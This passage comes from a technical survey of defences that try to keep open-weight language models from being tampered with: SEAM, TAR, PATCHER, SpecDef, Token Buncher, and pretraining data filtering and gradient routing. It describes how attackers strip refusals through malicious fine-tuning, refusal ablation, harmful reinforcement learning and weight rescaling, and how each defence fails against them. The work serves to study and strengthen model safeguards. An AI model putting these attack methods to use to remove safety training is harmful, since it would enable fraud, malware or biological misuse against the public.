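$$L_{ul}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{adv}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\qquad L_{up}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{aln}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

where f_θ(x) is the model's output for a request x, y is the answer in the dataset, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. D_adv pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, the unlearning loss L_ul pushes the model away from those answers, so an abuser needs more steps to reach them and does more damage on the way. In practice SEAM takes a logarithm of this term to stop it from overwhelming the rest of the model's training. D_aln pairs the same requests with refusals, and L_up, the utility preservation loss, trains the model to give them. The constants α and β balance the terms, and Wang and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.01.

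A model with only two weights illustrates the trap. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the ordinary gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. An abuser takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient, which changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights. The harmful loss therefore falls by about 0.1, while the ordinary loss rises by about (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. The abuser gets a model that is more willing to comply with harmful requests but worse at ordinary tasks. If the ordinary gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the same step would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.08, and the model would also get slightly better at ordinary tasks.

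To change the angle between two gradients, SEAM has to account for how each gradient changes as the weights change. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for a model with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it by computing the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights and taking the difference.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, mostly on Llama 2 7B, SEAM only slightly reduced ordinary performance before any attack, from an average of 51.6% to 50.8% on four benchmarks. Weak harmful fine-tuning left the model mostly safe, while the strongest attack pushed its average benchmark score below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. They counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score passed 10% while its benchmark score stayed above 30%, and no attack in their main series met both conditions. In another test, an attack using kinds of harm that were not in SEAM's training data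 narrowly succeeded by that standard, leaving the model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a benchmark score of 49.7%. The unprotected model scored 27.1% for harmfulness after the same attack.

The two-weight example also shows a weakness, because unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some directions lower the harmful loss without raising the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that tried to preserve ordinary ability, but they leave more careful attacks of that kind to future work.

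### What happens when somebody else runs the attacks

The designers of a defence choose which attacks to test it against, and they can't easily think of attacks they didn't prepare for. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering under the same rules. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. An attempt counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search sometimes produced models that agreed to every request but had become useless. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%.

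The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models don't seem safer. In a separate, smaller trial, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.83 under the same attack.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened and published. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The 10% cap doesn't cover this loss, because it limits only the damage relative to the defended model's performance before the attack.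 Few developers would publish a model that had lost more than half its score on this test for a modest reduction in harm.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, using the inventors' recommended settings. With four of them, the average score under malicious attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One was the method from *Booster* (2024), which simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the model if that step makes harmful answers much more likely.

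Booster did much better when the attack was weaker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short run in which very few of the examples were harmful, and tuned Booster's settings against it. The harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41, also from 0.56, on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full attack, no setting of Booster brought the score below 0.82.

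The weak attack is a fair test, but of a different threat. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can screen a customer's data and limit how long training runs, so few harmful examples may get through. A careless deployer whose company documents contain some harmful material may also train on only a few such examples. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove refusal faces no such limits. Rosati and colleagues draw the same line between a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidents, and a "security regime", where there is a motivated attacker. Most of the good results in this field are for the safety regime. CRL, a method used to harden another model in *TamperBench*, shows the same pattern. It lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

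### Removing refusal without any training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the abuser will use gradients. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and its loss contains no term for any other kind. SEAM trains the model so that steps along the harmful gradient degrade its general performance. Refusal ablation takes no such steps, so it can make the model compliant without triggering that damage. The abuser also doesn't usually need to teach the model anything. A model whose original training data covered fraud and malware still has that knowledge after safety training, and refusal only stops it from answering.

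Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B and then applied refusal ablation to them. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that each model answered harmfully, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after ablation | MMLU before | MMLU after ablation |
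|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

Ablation did not trigger the loss of capability that SEAM is designed to cause in a tampered model. The ablated model complied with most harmful requests and lost 1.5 points on MMLU, only slightly more than the original model lost. On two other benchmarks, ablation raised the SEAM model's rate of harmful answers above 90%.

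TAR's result is harder to interpret because the figures for harmful answers assume the abuser tries 96 versions of the edit, and a request counts as answered if any version works. With a single version, chosen in advance, the SEAM model still answered 58% of the requests, but the TAR model answered only 6%, barely more than before the edit. On this benchmark at least, TAR seems to have changed something that ablation depends on. The loss of capability was again large, about 20 points on MMLU. Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM on different data and TAR against shorter simulated attacks than in the original work, so their versions may be stronger or weaker than the originals.

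Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) borrows TAR's idea of simulating an attack during training, but the attack it simulates is refusal ablation. It then adjusts the model so that the ablated version assigns lower probability to harmful answers. On a small Gemma 3 model, ART cut ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 0% to 11%.

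On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%. The best combination was ART added to TAR, with fine-tuning succeeding 43% of the time and ablation 67%. In the same test, SEAM alone reduced the success rate of fine-tuning only from 76.6% to 73.4%, a much weaker result than originally reported.

A developer can keep adding rehearsals of newly discovered attacks to training, but an abuser needs only one attack that the developer missed and can look for it after the weights are released. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself, which is the aim of data filtering.

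### Longer rehearsals

If simulated attacks make a model tougher, longer simulated attacks might make it tougher still. The trouble is cost, since TAR runs a fresh attack for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, offers a way round this with a method called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights, and uses that same change for as many as 1,000 updates. The loss for each update is

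$$L_{def}(\theta)=\alpha\,L_{CE}(\theta+\delta,\,D_{safe})+(1-\alpha)\,L_{CE}(\theta,\,D_{safe})$$

where δ is the recorded change, D_safe pairs harmful requests with safe answers, and L_CE is the loss for reproducing those answers. The first term asks the model to answer safely even after someone has added the attack to its weights, and the second asks the same of the untouched model. The constant α, here 0.5, divides the effort between them. At α = 1, training sometimes produced a model that wrote incoherent text.

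A mathematical argument in the paper explains why the length of the rehearsal matters. The defender wants the gradient that would improve the model after the real attack, but has only an estimate from the simulated one. For a small step size η, the relative error σ of that estimate satisfies

$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{test}+M_+G\,(T_{test}-T_{train})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, G limits how much larger the harmful gradient can be than the safe one, and O(η²) stands for terms that are negligible when η is small. The second part of the bound shrinks to zero as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first part remains and grows with the length of the real attack, so the guarantee weakens the longer an abuser trains.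 Reusing an old attack adds only to the O(η²) terms, which is why PATCHER can do it without loosening the bound much.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. After malicious fine-tuning, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary refusal training. That is a relative reduction of 67.5%, and the reductions on two other benchmarks were 53.4% and 54.8%. PATCHER took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.5 times as long when the simulated attacks ran in parallel on other processors. Lengthening the rehearsal from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but extending it beyond 300 helped little.

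These results are better than most in the field, but the attack was fairly mild, since most of its training examples were ordinary maths problems. PATCHER's advantage shrank as the attacker's dataset grew, and also when the attack used an unfamiliar kind of harmful data. In one test with unfamiliar data, the PATCHER-trained model gave harmful answers to 71.4% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

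TAR did worse than ordinary refusal training in this comparison. After the standard attack, 91.2% of its answers on AdvBench were harmful. Kuo's group had found that TAR helped more against fine-tuning than any other existing defence they tried, while *TamperBench* found a small benefit on one model and none on two others. It is hard for developers to rely on a defence whose effect varies this much with the model and with who trains it.

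### Slowing harmful learning down

Another line of work leaves the model's behaviour alone and tries to make further training very slow. Rosati and colleagues developed the theory behind this approach and a method based on it, SpecDef. It relies on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots and increases the loss. Plain gradient descent therefore needs a step size of about 1/L, where L is the highest curvature it meets. If a developer raises L a thousandfold in one direction, the abuser has to take steps a thousand times smaller, which makes progress in all the other directions very slow. If L is large enough, the steps become so small that they are lost to numerical rounding.

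SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. It picks a few of the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform one layer's values into the next, and greatly magnifies their strongest effects. It then inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the magnification. The outputs stay the same, just as a number does when it is multiplied by 1,000 and then divided by 1,000, but the magnification still affects training. The procedure took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

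Rosati and colleagues prove that SpecDef slows training when nobody is trying to get round it. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about SpecDef, or about any of a broad class of similar defences, can restore fast training by enlarging the model. The increase needed grows only in proportion to the model's original size, so an organisation with the hardware to fine-tune the model can easily manage it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future methods will have to do something other than control the speed of learning.

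SpecDef also slows all further training, including harmless training. A firm that wants to adapt the model to its own documents faces the same obstacle as a fraudster, and has less reason to study how to remove it. Because SpecDef only slows training, it has no obvious effect on refusal ablation, which doesn't involve training.

### Defences against harmful reinforcement learning

In most of the attacks so far, the abuser supplies harmful answers and the model learns to imitate them. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates its attempts, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. An abuser can use the same method with a scorer that rewards harm and a list of harmful requests, without supplying any answers.

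*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning with equal computing power and found reinforcement learning more dangerous. Imitation training strong enough to remove most of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals also cut its score on school maths problems from 89.4% to between 33% and 49%. After harmful reinforcement learning, the model gave more harmful answers and still scored 89.2%. That difference in ability matters more than the refusal rate to someone who wants a capable agent.

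Harmful reinforcement learning also undermines the existing defences, which are designed to resist training that makes a model imitate harmful examples. SEAM, Booster and two other defences all lost their effect within 50 steps of harmful reinforcement learning. After one common form of it, the SEAM version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 71.9% of the requests in one benchmark, little better than the 78.6% for a model with no added defence.

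The defence that Feng and colleagues propose, also called Token Buncher, removes something that reinforcement learning needs. Suppose the trainer samples four answers to a harmful request, and the scorer gives three refusals 0 and one helpful answer 1. The average is 0.25, the helpful answer beats it, and the update makes such answers more likely. If all four are the same refusal, they all get the same score. None of them beats the average, and the update has nothing to reinforce. The paper states this as a bound:

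$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient that drives the training, where J is the average reward. C is a constant, and H̄ is the average entropy of the model's answers, which measures how much they vary. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the scorer rewards.

Token Buncher therefore trains the model to answer harmful requests with almost no variation, while a second term in the training objective keeps its answers to harmless requests close to what they were. An abuser might respond by rewarding varied answers, so the method also adds random noise among the words that the model would hardly ever choose in reply to a harmful request. Training that makes those words more likely also amplifies the noise, and the model starts to write gibberish.

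Across three models and four forms of harmful reinforcement learning, the defended models gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time, compared with 43% to 86% for the undefended ones. The defence hardly changed the models' ability on ordinary tasks, and they could still learn new harmless tasks. When the attack used harmful requests of a very different style, about 14% of the answers were harmful. Adding a small amount of similar data to the defence reduced that to 0.5% or less, but this helps only if the developer thinks to add it before release.

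A larger gap is that an abuser can start with imitation and then move on to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues found that this sequence restored some harmfulness but also removed much of the model's ability, especially when they added SEAM to their own defence, Token Buncher. They don't claim to have closed the gap, and Token Buncher has not yet had the kind of outside testing that exposed serious weaknesses in TAR and SEAM.

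Cao (2025) independently developed a related design in *Fight Fire with Fire*, training the model to reject harmful requests with very short, uninformative replies, so that a scorer used in malicious training has little content to score. Ordinary models' harm scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 steps of malicious training, while the defended models' scores were still at 2 or below after 200 steps.

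### Would any of this protect an agent?

None of these papers tested its defence on agent tasks. They measured refusal with single harmful requests in chat, and ability mostly with exam questions, maths problems and conversation. Even the work on reinforcement learning, the method closest to how developers train agents, scored individual written answers rather than sequences of actions. Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out once they have tools, so a model whose chat refusals survive tampering could still comply as an agent, even if nobody has tampered with it. A defence like Token Buncher, which makes the model's replies to harmful requests uniform, might have particular trouble with agents because their behaviour also depends on web pages, files and error messages that vary from one run to the next.

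SEAM might work better for agents than for chat, at least against fine-tuning, because small losses of ability add up over long tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't recover from them. If tampering lowers that chance to 95%, the agent will finish only about 36% of the time. Damage that is barely noticeable in a chat test could therefore make a tampered agent much less useful to an abuser.

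## Can a dangerous ability be left out of the weights?

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so an abuser only has to remove the refusals. A developer can instead try to build a model that lacks this knowledge, so that its answers would be useless even if it didn't refuse. The abuser would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data as well as computing time.

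One way to get such a model is unlearning, or training a finished model further to suppress a subject. This takes little compute, but it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. The version of TAR that suppressed biology had this weakness. Another common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the intermediate values that a model computes when it processes text about the unwanted subject.

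The alternative is to keep the model from learning the subject during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Researchers mostly test this with harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as general virology or all of medicine.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering documents

Much of the later work builds on *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons but are otherwise normal. To make a blocklist, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, passed without further checks.

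Many of the flagged documents were harmless, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles about food hygiene. The researchers therefore added a second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted material and drops those that score above a threshold. Because the word search clears most documents first, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

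O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, contained more scientific and instructional text than the main stage. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker filter used the classifier only in the final stage and dropped 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered one, so any difference in knowledge came from the content of the data.

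The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

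Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the documents used to build the blocklist. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Before any tampering, it suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. A deployer who fine-tunes a model on company documents would therefore be much less likely to accidentally restore an ability removed by filtering than one suppressed by circuit breaking. Adding circuit breaking to filtering still helped, because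 models with both were harder to manipulate through prompts and changes to their intermediate values. Training on deliberately false biology did not help, and often improved the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 can probably run thousands. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 if the abuser already has the data. Getting the data may be more expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an abuser would need more dangerous material than they contain.

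### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one paragraph matters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages, so a model can learn from a few sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier uses the surrounding text, so it can treat "virus" as a medical term in one sentence and a computing term in another.

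Researchers tested two versions of token filtering, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

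Rathi and Radford then trained models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared each with unfiltered models trained for different lengths of time. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

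The advantage over unlearning also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one trained with placeholders, and about two-thirds as many as one trained with document filtering. Larger models of every kind needed less retraining as a share of their original training, but the gap widened because this share fell fastest for the unlearned models.

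Rathi and Radford found that token filtering with placeholders made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused unseen medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused other questions by mistake. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters tokens can therefore add refusal as a second safeguard.

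### DETER: training against the subject

Filtering withholds text about a subject but doesn't push the model away from learning it by other routes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the withheld text to do that. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. The model trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

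$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{keep})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{med})$$

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the loss for predicting the next token, and η is the step size. D_keep is the filtered training data and D_med the set of medical documents. The constant c sets the strength of the suppression, which was 5 in most of the main runs and 3 for the largest model.

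Steps of the second kind often damage general ability when applied to a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that they do less harm during pretraining because the ordinary steps maintain useful predictions on other subjects. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU models had also gone through document filtering.

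| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

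DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times at the smallest model size to 20 times at the largest. The largest DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one. It got somewhat worse at biology, with its loss on biology questions rising by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 novels, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every method in the table failed within the attack budget. The experiments also suggest that a model's apparent lack of knowledge is a poor guide to how well it resists retraining. In one variant, the ordinary and suppressing steps shared the running averages that the training software uses to adjust each step. This seemed to remove far more of the model's medical knowledge, but nearly all of the additional effect disappeared within the first few steps of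 retraining.

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, most likely because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer factual questions. A model can probably pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. The studies also used different subjects and model sizes, so comparing methods within one study is more informative than comparing token counts between the two.

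### Confining an ability to a removable part

All these filters depend on labels, which are hard to get right for billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it catches is relevant. A more lenient filter would let more of the dangerous text through. Another option is to train the model on everything while controlling which weights store a dangerous subject, then delete those weights before release.

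Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). A training example normally produces a gradient that changes weights throughout the model. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the kind of data. A zero stops the gradient from flowing through that part of the network, so the mask determines which weights each example can change.

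Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called SGTM (selective gradient masking). It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, biology in their main test. If θ_b stands for the reserved weights and θ_r for all the others, text labelled as biology updates the model with the gradient

$$\big(\nabla_{\theta_b}\ell,\;0\big)$$

so θ_r doesn't change. When the model trains on text labelled as something else, SGTM switches the reserved part off, which teaches the rest of the model to work without it. Text with no confident label updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets θ_b to zero.

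The method still works well when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject mostly changes the reserved part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Filtering by the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

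The biology test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After deletion, it took 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to normal, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the 92 million figure. Those 92 million tokens equal about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data, so an abuser would have to repeat much of the training on that subject. SGTM slowed training on general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

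GRAM, a method from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, handles several subjects at once. It adds small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. The layer's output is

$$h_{out}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{in})$$

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Virology text always trains the virology module but trains the core only some of the time. With four modules, one training run can yield 16 models with different combinations of abilities.

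In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed unwanted subjects about as thoroughly as filtering, and both methods worked better on larger models. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM worked better than filtering. After removal, the GRAM model did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

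A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the dangerous modules rather than just switch them off. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back up fully restores its ability, and anyone who downloads the module could do this. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

There is still little evidence that GRAM resists tampering. The researchers retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, which they describe as the amount available to a limited adversary. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

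### What it costs to put an ability back

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. To see how well this worked, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the model on some human viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, which took 0.72 hours on a single high-end processor, the model predicted the genome of a held-back species about as well as harmless DNA.

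The ability that returned so quickly was narrow. The held-back species belonged to the same genus as the viruses in the fine-tuning data, so their genomes were similar. When the researchers held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning improved the predictions by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

Predicting a genome is also far from designing a dangerous virus. Wei and colleagues tested a task somewhat closer to design by having the model rank mutations by their effect on a virus. The correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which approached the result for a different model trained without filtering. In a later summary, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use.

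Evo 2 had some of the ability before any fine-tuning. Using the model's intermediate values instead of its output, the researchers could predict the effects of mutations about as well as with the unfiltered model. What Evo 2 had learned from other organisms evidently applied to viruses too, although the developers had taken the low correlation in its output as a sign that it lacked this knowledge.

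Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering more directly by training matching protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

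Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time for the largest model, compared with about $15 at 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but a hundredfold increase would still leave it below $8,000, and the trend is uncertain because each model was trained only once. Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their original training to relearn what was removed, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford found for text.

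Public databases already contain most of the relevant protein data, so an abuser wouldn't have to pay experts to assemble it. Filtering the training data is therefore a much weaker barrier for protein models than it might be for a language model whose missing knowledge is scattered or secret. In either case, one capable team could restore what was filtered out and publish the resulting model, just as people already publish models stripped of their refusals.

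### Does ignorance guarantee slow relearning?

Experiments can only show how a model responds to the attacks that researchers try. A proof would give developers firmer assurance, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to prove that a model with no information about a subject must be slow to learn it. Rosati also led the work on SpecDef.

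Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you guess another. If a developer removes every document in a harmful dataset, and nothing else in training depends on that dataset, the mutual information between the dataset and the weights is zero. But how fast a model learns depends on how its outputs change when its weights change, which mutual information doesn't measure.

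A tiny example makes the point. Suppose a model receives a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and the harmful task is to output the same number. The model computes ax, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It outputs 0 for every input, so its answers reveal nothing about the task. Because x² = 1, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(ax-x)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

and its gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at the start. One step of size 1 against the gradient changes a from 0 to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly. It had no information about the task, but it already received the right input in the right form. A large model with a good general education in science may be similarly close to some dangerous abilities.

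Rosati and colleagues also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some of the weights, as SpecDef does, to change the speed of further training without changing the outputs. They then trained the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and recorded the models' accuracy on those questions and on others not used in training.

| Model | Training questions | Unseen questions |
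|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with weights rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues overstate their results on the training questions when they conclude that the filtered model's resistance is simply an artefact of how its weights are scaled. A model can memorise the answers to questions it trains on, so unseen questions are the better test. On unseen questions, rescaling closed a little over half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining six points could partly be chance, since there were only three runs of each model and the filtered model's scores varied by about five points. The test also compares a sped-up filtered model with the original unfiltered one. An abuser could try to speed up either model, so a fairer test would compare the fastest version of each.

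The argument about guarantees holds regardless of this experiment. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what a developer can certify, but that filtering may still be useful. A developer who reports that a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps should also say which attacks it was tested against and whether anyone first tried changes that take little compute, such as rescaling.

### Which abilities can a developer leave out?

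The one-step example works because the model only has to connect things it already knows. It can't work out facts that don't follow from its other knowledge, such as the result of a particular laboratory experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge of this kind, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data.

They expect filtering to work less well for tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. They tested another group's models, which were trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. The bank fraud in the earlier example doesn't require rare facts either. A fake email from a bank looks much like a real one, so a developer couldn't filter out a model's ability to write it without also removing its ability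 to write ordinary business letters.

Hacking ability is harder to leave out than virology knowledge, and it matters more for agents. It takes some specialised knowledge, but also the general programming skill that customers want most. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps this much with a useful one. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the researchers measured its removal by how well the model predicted such papers. That measure is weak evidence of whether an agent without the module could still break into a company's network.

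None of these studies tested an agent. The largest language model in them has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train it to hold a conversation or use tools. An agent with a search tool may also be able to look up what its developer left out.

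## Does leaving knowledge out still help when the agent has tools?

Filtering keeps a subject out of a model's weights, but an agent also draws on its context, which is all the text the scaffold has passed to it so far, including the task, the files it has opened and the results of its searches. Adding a missing fact to the context takes almost no effort and doesn't change the weights. Retraining the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models took hours, whereas a search tool can return a biology paper in seconds.

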